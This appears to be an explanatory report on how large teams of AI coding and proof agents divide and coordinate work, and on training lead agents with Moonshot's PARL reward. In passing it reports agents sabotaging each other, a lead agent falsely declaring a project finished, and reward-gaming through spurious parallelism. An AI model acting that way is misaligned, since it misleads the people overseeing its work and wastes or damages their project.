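Self-direction did better in Anthropic's search for security flaws, a job that divides easily. The company gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview the same prompt, a shared forum and a set of 15 open-source projects. The agents chose where to search and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent then judged whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on a section of code assigned in advance.

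The self-directing team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the pre-assigned agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The self-directing team used roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the pre-assigned agents, which makes it look three times as efficient.

But the two groups didn't search the same code. The pre-assigned agents were told to stay in each project's core directories, and about half of the team's 266 flaws lay outside them. The team used at most about 200,000 tokens for each flaw it found inside those directories, a figure that includes all the tokens it used elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two yields comparable. The pre-assigned agents found only 21 flaws, so the remaining gap could easily be chance.

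So most of the apparent advantage came from the agents' freedom to search where flaws were easier to find. This is a real benefit of letting agents choose their subtasks, but a person could have got some of it by assigning the other directories too.

The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. But the pre-assigned agents found just 9 flaws that the team missed, while the team found 254 that the pre-assigned agents missed. The team had about four times the tokens, and its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The experiment changed too many things at once to show how much each one helped.

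An agent that misses a flaw also doesn't spoil what another has found, and reading tasks in general tend to limit the harm one agent's mistakes do to the others' work. The agents here shared a goal too, whereas in another of Anthropic's tests, agents with incompatible goals sabotaged each other.

### Why copies of one model pick the same task

In an early version of the game test, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked each agent in a team to create something impressive. Although the agents could talk to one another, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

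An agent's choices depend on its model, scaffold and context, so agents that share all three will tend to see the same task as the most obvious one to do next. Ten human programmers starting on a project would spread out somewhat even without a plan, because they differ in training, taste and experience.

Some simple probability shows how serious this is. Suppose N agents choose among K subtasks at the same moment, and each has the same preferences. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that the chance of their all choosing different subtasks is at most

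(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If four agents independently choose among the first four payment subtasks, the chance that they all pick different ones is ¾ × ½ × ¼, or about 9%. That is the best case, in which the agents have no favourite. If each has a 60% chance of picking checkout and is equally likely to pick any of the other three, the chance falls to about 3%.

Making the agents more random can at best bring them up to that limit. Giving them different titles may not help either. Yuan and colleagues had two agents collect eight coloured balls. The agents chose at the same time, without exchanging messages, and if both picked the same ball, neither got it. With randomness switched off, they never finished, even when one was called the leader and the other the follower. The titles didn't determine which agent should take which ball, so after each collision both agents changed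 their choices in the same way and collided again.

Agents succeeded when each one planned a division of the work for the whole team, based on information they could all see, and then took the part that went with its title. Two copies of a model tend to produce the same plan, so their similarity now helps. Across all the tests of this kind, including those with targets that agents had to take together, success rose to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other's next move.

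*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) found a similar benefit with simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal. When two robots wanted the same goal, each separately asked its own copy of a model which robot should have it. The copies agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts with five of the seven models, and in 61% and 71% with the other two, both older Llama models. A fixed rule favouring the lowest-numbered robot would always produce agreement, but teams finished 0.3 to 2.8 steps sooner on average when the models decided.

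The robots all had the same map and table of distances. Programming agents have usually read different files, so they can arrive at different plans. Developers usually rely on simpler ways to prevent agents from duplicating work. The compiler team's task files, for example, kept two agents from claiming the same task. Dochkina's fixed order has a similar effect, because each agent can see which parts are already done. Her fully autonomous agents had no such signal, and she attributes their low scores to several of them taking the same role.

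### Rules without roles

The largest team in these experiments had no lead and no assigned roles. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave up to 1,024 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol the same prompt, apart from an identifying number. The task was to rebuild programs from ProgramBench in six hours. Each agent worked through the same cycle:

1. It looked at what others had done and tried out the original program.
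2. It announced which part it would take, and settled any overlap by direct message.
3. It wrote the code and compared its behaviour with the original's.
4. It merged the result, posted a short summary and chose its next part.

The researchers also staggered the start to keep agents from making identical choices. One agent joined every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that, so the last of the 1,024 arrived after about an hour and three-quarters. Agents that joined late could see many claims already on the board and choose different work.

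On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, a single agent passed an average of 19.3% of the hidden tests. Teams of 8 passed 20.7%, teams of 32 passed 26.5% and teams of 128 passed 28.8%. The researchers tried 1,024 agents only on pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. That team passed 55.1% of pandoc's tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 33.9% for one. Whenever the single agent stopped early, the scaffold prompted it to keep looking for new work, which made the comparison fairer.

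Some agents took on roles nobody had assigned them. In teams of 128, agents began choosing reviewers who had worked on similar code, and two agents agreed on a routine for testing and merging that others then copied. Among the 1,024 agents, several specialised in merging other agents' work. An agent could ask several of these integrators at once and hand its code to the first that answered, whereas Cursor's engineers had dropped their integrator because it held everyone up. Zhan and colleagues picked these examples from the records, and they don't report how common such behaviour was or whether it raised the scores.

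The teams were also less free than the lack of roles suggests. People had set the working cycle, message rules and summary format. Forty-five minutes before the end, the scaffold sent every agent an instruction to stop adding features and get existing work merged. The results, which come from tests that a program either passes or fails, fit Dochkina's view that agents can manage without roles if they have a good procedure.

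The results don't show that a team is better off without a lead, because every team in the experiment was leaderless. The comparison was also at equal time, so 128 agents could use far more tokens than one. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* tested only teams with a lead and up to 16 workers, and it leaves open who should assign roles in much larger ones.

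## How large agent teams keep track of shared work

When agents choose their own subtasks, the plan exists only in the record they keep of it. Agents in a team of two or three can read everything their teammates have done, but agents in a team of hundreds can't, so they rely on the record to see what is left to do, what has to wait and what another agent is already changing.

### What the record has to do

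Suppose the refund agent in the payment job has just found that the order database needs a new field. For the team to change its plan without a person stepping in, the agents have to be able to:

1. claim a task, so that only one agent adds the field;
2. record dependencies, so that checkout, refunds and the accounts report wait for the field;
3. see what is finished, including whether the checkout agent has already built its part without the field and has to reopen it;
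4. merge their changes into the common version;
5. release abandoned tasks, so that another agent can take over if the one adding the field crashes.

As in LATTE's task diagram, the dependencies form a graph, with an arrow from each task to those that have to wait for it. The arrows can't form a loop, because the tasks in it would wait for each other forever. A task is ready when every task it waits for is finished. Four of the five subtasks in the shop's original plan were ready at the start. In the new plan, only two of the six are, the database field and the saved cards, so two of the four agents have nothing useful to do until the field is in place. If the agents had only a plain list of the six tasks, the two idle ones would probably start on something they couldn't finish.

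Two agents can claim the same task if both see that it is free before either writes its name beside it. A lock prevents this by letting only the agent that holds it change the list. Another remedy is optimistic concurrency control, which lets any agent read the list at any time but rejects an agent's change if the list has changed since that agent last read it. The agent then reads the list again and picks another task. The task files in Carlini's compiler project work much like this, with Git rejecting such changes.

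Neither remedy deals with an agent that claims a task and never finishes it. Ordinary software often handles this with a lease, which is a claim that expires unless its holder renews it. If the lease is too short, two agents may end up working on the same task, and if it is too long, the task sits idle after its agent crashes.

### Equal agents and a locked file

The agents in Cursor's first team for its browser project had equal status and coordinated through a shared file with a lock. Lin describes how each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock.

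Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. If an agent works for w minutes on a task and holds the lock for another h minutes, one agent alone finishes a task every w + h minutes. A team of any size can finish at most one every h minutes, because only one agent can hold the lock at a time. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore

(w + h) / h.

If the lock was in constant use, a twofold or threefold speed-up means agents held it for a third to a half of each cycle. In that case, four agents or twenty would be no faster than three.

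The agents also misused the lock. Some forgot to release it, some failed while holding it, and some changed the file without it. Further instructions didn't help. Lin's team switched to optimistic concurrency control, which was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. A shared list can show that a hard task is open, but it doesn't give any agent a reason to take it, and no agent took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish.

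Cursor therefore gave up equal status and separated planners from workers. In one version, a single agent both planned and supervised. That version failed because the agent paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too early. Lin attributes this to the agent having too many duties. In the final design, which has a tree of planners, workers no longer consult a shared file or one another. They report their work, concerns and findings to the planners, which keep receiving reports even after they think they have finished. In the payment job, a worker would report the refund rule to the planner in charge of refunds, which could pass it up the tree.

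This team wrote over a million lines of code in about a week and, at its peak, made around 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Lin later called it a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

Cursor published no scores for the designs it dropped, so its switch from equal agents to planners rests on its engineers' judgement. Zhan and colleagues tested leaderless teams of up to 1,024 agents, which didn't stall in this way. Those teams used a newer model and had detailed rules for announcing, claiming and merging work, so Cursor's agents may have stalled as much because of weak rules and earlier models as because they had no leader.

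### A job that offered only one task

The 16 agents that built Carlini's C compiler in February 2026 had no planner. While many tests were failing, they didn't need one, because each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis.

Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and got stuck. Because compiling the kernel is one large job that either works or fails, the system for claiming tasks was little help. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

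Carlini divided the job for them with the help of GCC, an established compiler that he could trust to be right:

1. A script compiles a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and all the others, which are most of them, with GCC.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the bug isn't in the agents' share of the files.
3. If it fails, the script gives some of that share back to GCC and tries again, until only a few suspect files remain.

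Suppose ten files in the kernel trigger bugs. If the agents' compiler has to handle every file, all 16 agents hit the same bug first. If each agent tests a random tenth of the files, it gets one of those ten on average, and only one or two agents hit any given bug, so the agents can fix different bugs in parallel. Afterwards Carlini still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

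Although the project is known for having no lead, a person made an important decision about how to divide the work. The agents chose tasks well enough while the tests split the work into separate pieces. Nobody knows whether they would have found the GCC method themselves, and that method worked only because a finished compiler for the same language already existed.

Carlini used a similar idea to speed up testing. Agents can't tell how much time is passing and would spend hours running tests, so he gave them a quick option that ran 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents, so together they covered far more of the suite.

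The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three families of processor, although on one of them it relies on GCC for part of the start-up code. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

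### Merging the work of hundreds of agents

The best evidence that the shared record matters comes from Cursor's later work on SQLite. Lin gave an older and a newer version of the agent team the same manual, models and time limit. After four hours, depending on the models, the newer version passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite and the older one passed 11% to 77%. The figures below are from the Grok 4.5 runs. Cursor paused the older team's run before the end of its second hour because conflicts were accelerating.

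| | Older team | Newer team |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

In the older run, 1,173 agents had worked on the worst file. Three of the run's 54 packages dealt with SQL, a language for querying databases, because planners unaware of each other had built the same thing more than once.

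Cursor made several changes to prevent this. Planners now settle design questions themselves and must divide the work so that no two parts involve deciding the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to it. An agent can flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up.

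Agents tend to leave central code alone even when it has to change, so Cursor allows them to break it on purpose. An agent makes the change and leaves a comment explaining why, and everything that relied on the old design then fails to build. This rule would be especially useful for the refund problem. The refund agent could change how the shop stores orders without needing to know which agents that would affect. The checkout agent would hit an error, find the comment and adapt its own code.

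Cursor also changed how it handles merge conflicts. In the browser project, it left them to the workers. By the time of the SQLite work, Lin had found that workers are bad at resolving conflicts and usually overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves them instead. Unlike the integrator that Cursor dropped earlier, which all work had to pass through, this agent is used only when changes conflict.

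Because both teams ran the same models, the difference must come mostly from the scaffold. But Lin changed many things at once, so it isn't clear which changes mattered, and he appears to have run each combination once. Since the agents chose the subtasks in both versions, the comparison is about how to support agents that divide their own work. It doesn't show whether people would have divided it better.

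Large teams also have to decide how strict to be about errors. When Cursor required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could halt the browser project, and many agents would work on the same fix. Lin's team chose to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and fix them before release. Carlini instead became stricter late in his project. Agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he added automatic checks that blocked such changes. In both projects, the agents were changing one shared program, so one agent's mistake could stop the rest.

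### A graph that lets everyone start at once

Agents working on mathematical proofs can avoid much of this waiting and colliding. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step. Mathematicians call translating a published proof into such a language "formalising" it, and for a large proof this has traditionally taken specialists years. A large proof consists of many lemmas, smaller statements that lead up to the main one.

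*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents can't simply fill the gaps in a shared set of Lean files. Lean has to recompile everything that depends on a changed lemma, and the agents' edits interfere with one another. Some earlier projects coped by sending all changes through a single merge queue, which then became the bottleneck.

Their platform, also called Prove2Me, stores each statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after it goes up. Agents divide the work like this:

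1. An agent that wants to prove a theorem T writes a proof that relies on smaller statements, say L₁, L₂ and L₃. These may still be unproved.
2. Lean checks that proof, which establishes that if L₁, L₂ and L₃ are all true, then T is true.
3. Each smaller statement becomes an open task. Any agent can prove it or split it again, without downloading or compiling T.
4. When agents have proved all three, the platform marks T as proved, and the same rule applies to whatever depends on T.

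Unlike in the payment job, where a dependency makes an agent wait, an agent in Prove2Me can finish the proof of T before anyone has started on L₁. Programmers do something similar when they agree on an interface and build against a stand-in for the missing part. They have no guarantee that the finished part will behave like the stand-in, whereas Lean accepts a proof of L₁ only if it proves exactly that statement.

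Abandoned tasks are also less of a problem. Different agents can each write a proof of the same statement, so an agent that gives up doesn't block the others. But two agents may do the same work.

A bad division of work can still waste effort. While formalising a result called the Sensitivity Conjecture, one agent based a proof on a lemma that a second agent then proved false. The reasoning from the lemma was valid, but the proof could not be completed with a false lemma. The first agent then added a missing condition to the lemma, and the corrected version completed that branch.

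Prove2Me still leaves part of the division of work to people. Left to themselves, several agents may write the same lemma in incompatible forms, so none can use the others' proofs. The person who starts a project therefore approves a list of milestones, which are intermediate results with one official wording each. People check the goal, its definitions and these milestones, while agents can add further lemmas without review.

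Using Prove2Me, 6 agents formalised a textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. In an earlier project by Gloeckle and colleagues, about 30,000 centrally coordinated agents formalised a different textbook in a week, producing 130,000 lines. Chen and colleagues warn that the books and the models also differed, so they can't tell how much Prove2Me itself contributed.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

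Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It runs to 129 pages and rests on a large body of earlier work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise the theorem since 2024, with funding for five years. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days.

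#### The first run

The agents' first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. According to DAPLab, the Columbia University lab where two of Prove2Me's designers work, the agents had also duplicated each other's work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, where agents could look up which statements were still open and search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse.

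The only mathematics people wrote for this run was the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a part known as Mazur's theorem soon. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, and other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on its proof began.

The agents also revised the plan often, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. On the seventh day they restructured the graph so heavily that the number of proved theorems in it fell. On the ninth they found that a statement was false, corrected it and finished the whole branch in under three hours. They proved the last open statement at 10 pm on the eleventh day, and within seconds the platform had marked everything that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

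The agents were poor at judging how long tasks would take. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. Another step they had expected to take weeks took just over two hours. Assigning agents for the week based on those estimates would probably have put too many of them on the wrong tasks.

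Agents working in isolation produced a lot of repetition. According to an assessment Claude wrote after the run, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of lines elsewhere in the proof, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The graph recorded who had proved each main statement, but not the roughly 533,000 small helper lemmas inside the files.

The coordination platform plausibly explains why the project succeeded after earlier failures, because losing track of the project is the kind of problem a dependency graph ought to fix. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* treats the platform as the only change, but in Anthropic's account the successful run also had a new scaffold. Anthropic gives neither the size nor the length of the failed attempts. Peng also helped design Prove2Me, so the main accounts that credit it come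 from people with a stake in it.

#### The second run

Anthropic then tried a team without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers, each in a monitored sandbox without internet access. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead.

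The agents used Postgres, an ordinary database program, to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Postgres groups changes into transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all, so a thousand agents can write to it at once without corrupting it. Finished proofs went into a shared Git repository, where a grader checked them. Each agent had its own virtual machine. Anthropic had earlier put 100 agents on a single machine, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

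| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Research model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me | General database and Git |
| Supplied by people | One-line goal | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence route and 47 proved lemmas |
| Direction during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
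| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The second team was about nine times as fast because it needed a third as many tokens and produced them about three times as fast, at roughly 70 million an hour compared with 23 million. The higher rate is to be expected with far more agents at work. The saving in tokens is more interesting, but it has several possible causes.

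The second team used a newer model and had more material from people. The 60 statements it received were the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. Decomposing a proof is largely a matter of choosing milestones, so much of the decomposition was already done. The team also started with 47 lemmas from the first run. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show that agents do better when left alone, or that a general database is better than Prove2Me.

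It is unclear which team had more freedom. Nobody steered the second team once it had started, but people had given it milestones and a hierarchy. People occasionally instructed the first team, but its agents wrote every intermediate statement, though they followed a published account of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects.

The second team still had plenty of work to divide. The first proof used 29,511 theorems, or about 490 for each of the 60 statements, so even a proof a seventh as long would need many. The run is good evidence that a large team can organise work on that scale with general tools when it has a capable model and reliable milestones.

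### Why tests and proof checkers help so much

Automatic checks supply some of the information that the shared record has to provide. An agent can tell that its task is finished when the test passes or Lean accepts the proof. Failing tests and unproved statements serve as a list of tasks. After a merge, the same checks show whether anything has broken. But Carlini warns that the agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

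Another advantage of proofs is that correct parts add up to a correct whole. Once Lean has accepted the proof of T from L₁, L₂ and L₃, and the proofs of those three, nobody has to test T again. Software has no such guarantee, so the checkout and refund code can each pass their own tests but fail together if they record the payment company differently.

Even for proofs, someone has to check the graph as a whole. Prove2Me checks each proof against only the statements it relies on, so if one agent proved A from B and another proved B from A, both proofs would pass although neither statement had any support. After the first Fermat run, Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and confirmed that the graph had no loops. Buzzard also compiled the proof himself, looked for signs of cheating, and judged it extremely unlikely that the agents had exploited a flaw in Lean.

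Lean also can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of machine-proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case because the goal fits on one line and a program could confirm that it matched the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The goal of a payment migration would take pages to write, and at the start nobody knows some parts of it, such as the refund rule.

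All these projects also rebuilt something that already existed. The compiler agents could compare their results with GCC's, the database agents had a complete manual, and the Fermat agents had a published proof to follow. When the approach is already known, the agents have to find a good way to divide the work, which is easier than finding the approach.

Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment had no good automatic check and no original to copy, and the games were bad. The missing check may not be the main reason, since the game differed from the other projects in many ways. Coordination also got harder as teams grew. Anthropic found that agents merged a smaller share of proposed changes as teams went from 10 to 80 agents, and the drop was steep with the two oldest models.

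Agents tend to neglect whatever the checks and instructions leave out. Cursor's browser agents worked extensively on rarely used features when they were told only to implement the web's specifications, and they paid little attention to speed until Lin's team added explicit requirements and enforced time limits. The first Fermat proof is correct, but it takes almost six hours to compile on a 96-core machine. When its owners moved it to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files needed individual repair.

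## Training models to delegate

Anthropic's engineers controlled how many subagents their lead agent used by writing rules into its instructions. Developers can also train a model to make this kind of decision by having it lead many teams and rewarding the attempts that turn out well. This can teach habits that nobody knows how to write down as rules. But a model learns whatever the reward favours, which may not be good delegation.

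### Five decisions

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides delegation into five decisions. In the payment job, a lead agent would face all of them:

1. When to start a subagent. Adapting the accounts report may take the lead agent less time than explaining the shop's bookkeeping to another agent.
2. Whom to give the work. A cheap model may be good enough to move the saved cards but not to change the order database.
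3. What to tell it. The refund agent needs to know about the 60-day return period.
4. How to combine the results. The checkout code and the refund code have to record the payment company in the same way.
5. When to stop. Every subtask can be finished while refunds still fail, so the lead agent has to judge when it has tested enough.

Models usually learn to make such decisions through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. When a team of agents does the task, it is hard to tell which choices raised or lowered the score. If refunds fail at the end of the payment job, the cause could be a poor brief, a subagent's mistake or a bad merge, and a single score for the whole job doesn't distinguish between them.

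Of the 84 works in Zhang's survey, 23 assign credit to whole agents, 8 to a lead agent's decisions and only 2 to individual messages. So there is little published work on rewarding a good brief directly, although poor briefs and missing reports cause much of the performance loss in teams.

As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method in this hand-picked collection that explicitly trains an agent to decide when to stop, though one may exist elsewhere. Rewarding correct results teaches this indirectly, because an agent that gives up early will usually fail. But agents still often get the decision wrong, like the single agents that stopped too early in Lyu and colleagues' tests.

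### How Moonshot trained a lead agent

Zhang considers Moonshot's Kimi the clearest public example of a trained lead agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how Codex and Claude Code delegate, but in the public material Zhang examined, neither company says whether it trains its models to coordinate a team.

Moonshot calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL, and explains it in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). A training attempt works roughly like this:

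1. The lead agent receives a task. Besides ordinary tools such as web search, it has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a role, and another that assigns a subagent some work.
2. At each stage, the lead agent either uses an ordinary tool itself or starts a group of subagents that work in parallel.
3. Each subagent returns a single message, and the lead agent decides what to do next.
4. A program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the lead agent only.

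The subagents are frozen, meaning they run on earlier versions of the model and don't learn. Moonshot froze them because of the credit problem. A team can reach the right answer despite a subagent's mistake, or the wrong one even though most subagents did well, so rewarding every agent for the team's result would often reinforce bad work. Training all the agents at once can also be unstable, because the lead agent has to learn to manage subagents whose behaviour keeps changing. To save compute, Moonshot started with small models as subagents and moved to larger ones later.

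Freezing the subagents limits what the team can learn. The lead agent can learn to write better briefs, but the subagents can't learn to report surprises such as the refund rule. Failing to report surprises is one of the faults Cognition saw in its own teams. The lead agent would instead have to learn to ask for them in every brief.

#### Rewarding teamwork without rewarding waste

A lead agent that is still bad at delegating may score better by doing everything itself. It then stops delegating and never gets the practice it needs. Moonshot calls this serial collapse, and PARL tries to prevent it by adding a bonus for starting subagents. But this bonus creates the opposite problem, spurious parallelism, in which the lead agent collects the bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully. To discourage this, PARL adds a second bonus for subtasks that subagents complete.

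The full reward is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf,

where r_parallel is the bonus for starting subagents, r_finish is the bonus for completed subtasks, and r_perf measures the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

Suppose a correct result earns 1 and each bonus is worth up to 0.3 at first. These numbers are made up to illustrate how the incentives change.

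| Attempt | Reward early on | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent works alone, result correct | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Subagents finish their subtasks, result correct | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Subagents finish their subtasks, result wrong | 0.6 | 0 |
| Subagents finish nothing, result wrong | 0.3 | 0 |

Early in training, the lead agent gets some reward for delegating even when the attempt fails, so it keeps trying. By the end, the bonuses are gone and only the result is rewarded. The second bonus is an imperfect safeguard because a lead agent could collect it by assigning trivial subtasks that subagents always finish. Removing the bonuses takes away the reward for doing this.

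#### Critical steps

At the end of training, the reward in the table is the same for a correct result whether the lead agent used a team or not. What still favours a team is the way Moonshot limits time. A limit on the total number of steps would give teams no credit for working in parallel, so PARL limits "critical steps" instead. The idea comes from the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project. The formula is

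critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t),

where S_main,t is the number of steps the lead agent takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i,t is the number that subagent i takes in that stage. Only the slowest subagent in each group counts, because the others finish while it is still working.

Suppose the lead agent in the payment job spends one step reading the code, one starting four subagents and one running the final tests. The subagents take 12 steps for checkout, 25 for refunds, 8 for saved cards and 10 for the accounts report. The critical steps are then

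1 + (1 + 25) + 1 = 28,

although the agents take 58 steps between them. Other divisions of the same work give different results.

| Division | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 57 | 57 |
| Four subagents | 58 | 28 |
| Five subagents, with saved cards split into 4 and 4 | 58 | 28 |
| Five subagents, with refunds split into 13 and 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Four useful subagents and ten pointless ones taking 5 steps each | 108 | 28 |

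Splitting the saved cards gains nothing because refunds still take 25 steps. The measure therefore rewards a lead agent for finding the slowest part and dividing it. But it doesn't penalize the ten pointless subagents, which nearly double the work without lengthening the longest branch. Moonshot's reinforcement learning also includes a reward for saving tokens, which may discourage some of this waste.

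The formula also assumes that the lead agent waits for the whole group to finish. If the refund agent found the 60-day problem after 5 of its 25 steps, the lead agent would receive that finding only at the end of the stage, after the checkout code was written.

#### Tasks that favour a team

Moonshot trained the lead agent on tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents or downloading large numbers of files. It never told the lead agent to work in parallel during training. As training went on, both accuracy and the average number of agents working at once rose steadily.

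Moonshot says that the lead agent learns whether to delegate, as well as how. But delegating was usually the right choice in training tasks like these, so a lead agent trained this way gets less practice at recognising small repairs that it should do alone. Coding agents have done worse on such repairs with subagents switched on.

### Gains over a single agent

Moonshot compared the trained lead agent and its team with Kimi K2.5 working alone on WideSearch, a benchmark in which an agent fills in a large table from many web pages. The score combines the share of required entries the agent found with the share of its entries that are correct.

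| Test | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The gain on BrowseComp is much smaller against a better single agent. In the comparison above, the single agent failed a question if it filled its 256,000-token window. When Moonshot let it continue by discarding its history each time the window got too full, it scored 74.9%, which cut the team's lead by about four-fifths, to 3.5 points. The BrowseComp scores come from single runs. Most of the original gain therefore came from working around the window limit, which was also a large part of the benefit in Anthropic's research system.

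The WideSearch comparison has the same weakness, because that single agent could not clear its history either. Moonshot's own test shows a large gain, but Moonshot designed the tasks to suit a team, including reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

These comparisons also limit each agent's steps rather than the team's total. On BrowseComp, the lead agent could take 15 steps and every subagent 100, so a team with ten subagents could take over 1,000. The comparisons set a team with a trained lead agent against a single agent, so the results can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having several agents. A fairer test of PARL would give the same subagents to Kimi K2.5 before and after the training.

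The saving in time is more impressive. To score 30% on WideSearch, the team needed a third of the single agent's time, and to score 70% it needed less than a quarter. Between those targets, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, while the team's remained fairly low. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, describes a saving in critical steps that translates into a similar saving in time, so the exact figures may depend on how long each step takes. The figures also come from wide searches, which divide easily. In Li and colleagues' tests on code, switching on subagents usually made agents slower.

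In one of Moonshot's examples, the division of work was only partly the model's own. A user asked Kimi K2.5 to make a web page about a computer game from 32 videos totaling about 24 hours of play. The lead agent started 32 subagents, one for each video, and later 9 more to cut out clips. But in its reasoning, it cited a file with instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos, and any programmer would also have chosen one subagent per file.

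### What later Kimi models changed

Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the maximum team size from 100 to 300 subagents and the number of coordinated steps from 1,500 to 4,000. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the lead agent can also reassign work when a subagent fails or stalls.

A preview feature called Claw Groups lets people add their own agents, which may run on other models and devices. The lead agent then has to choose among agents it didn't create, based on their skills and tools. This makes the second decision harder than in PARL, where the lead agent created its own subagents. Moonshot says it uses Claw Groups for its marketing but gives no scores for the feature.

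Single agents improved more than teams did. The table shows scores on BrowseComp, with each single agent allowed to clear or summarise its history.

| Model | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 91.2% | – |

Each new model working alone outscored the previous model's team. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that Kimi K3 scored 90.4% when it used its million-token context window without clearing anything. On WideSearch, K2.6 alone scored 80.8%, just above the K2.5 team's 79.0%, though K2.6 could clear old search results and the earlier single agent could not.

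The K3 benchmark table has no team score, so it doesn't show whether the remaining gain of about 3 points has disappeared. Teams may still save time even where they no longer improve accuracy. Moonshot still offers a team mode with K3 and still credits PARL on its help page, *Agent Swarm*. For web research, the figures suggest that waiting a few months for a better model has raised accuracy more than adding a team to the current one.

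### Testing models as lead agents

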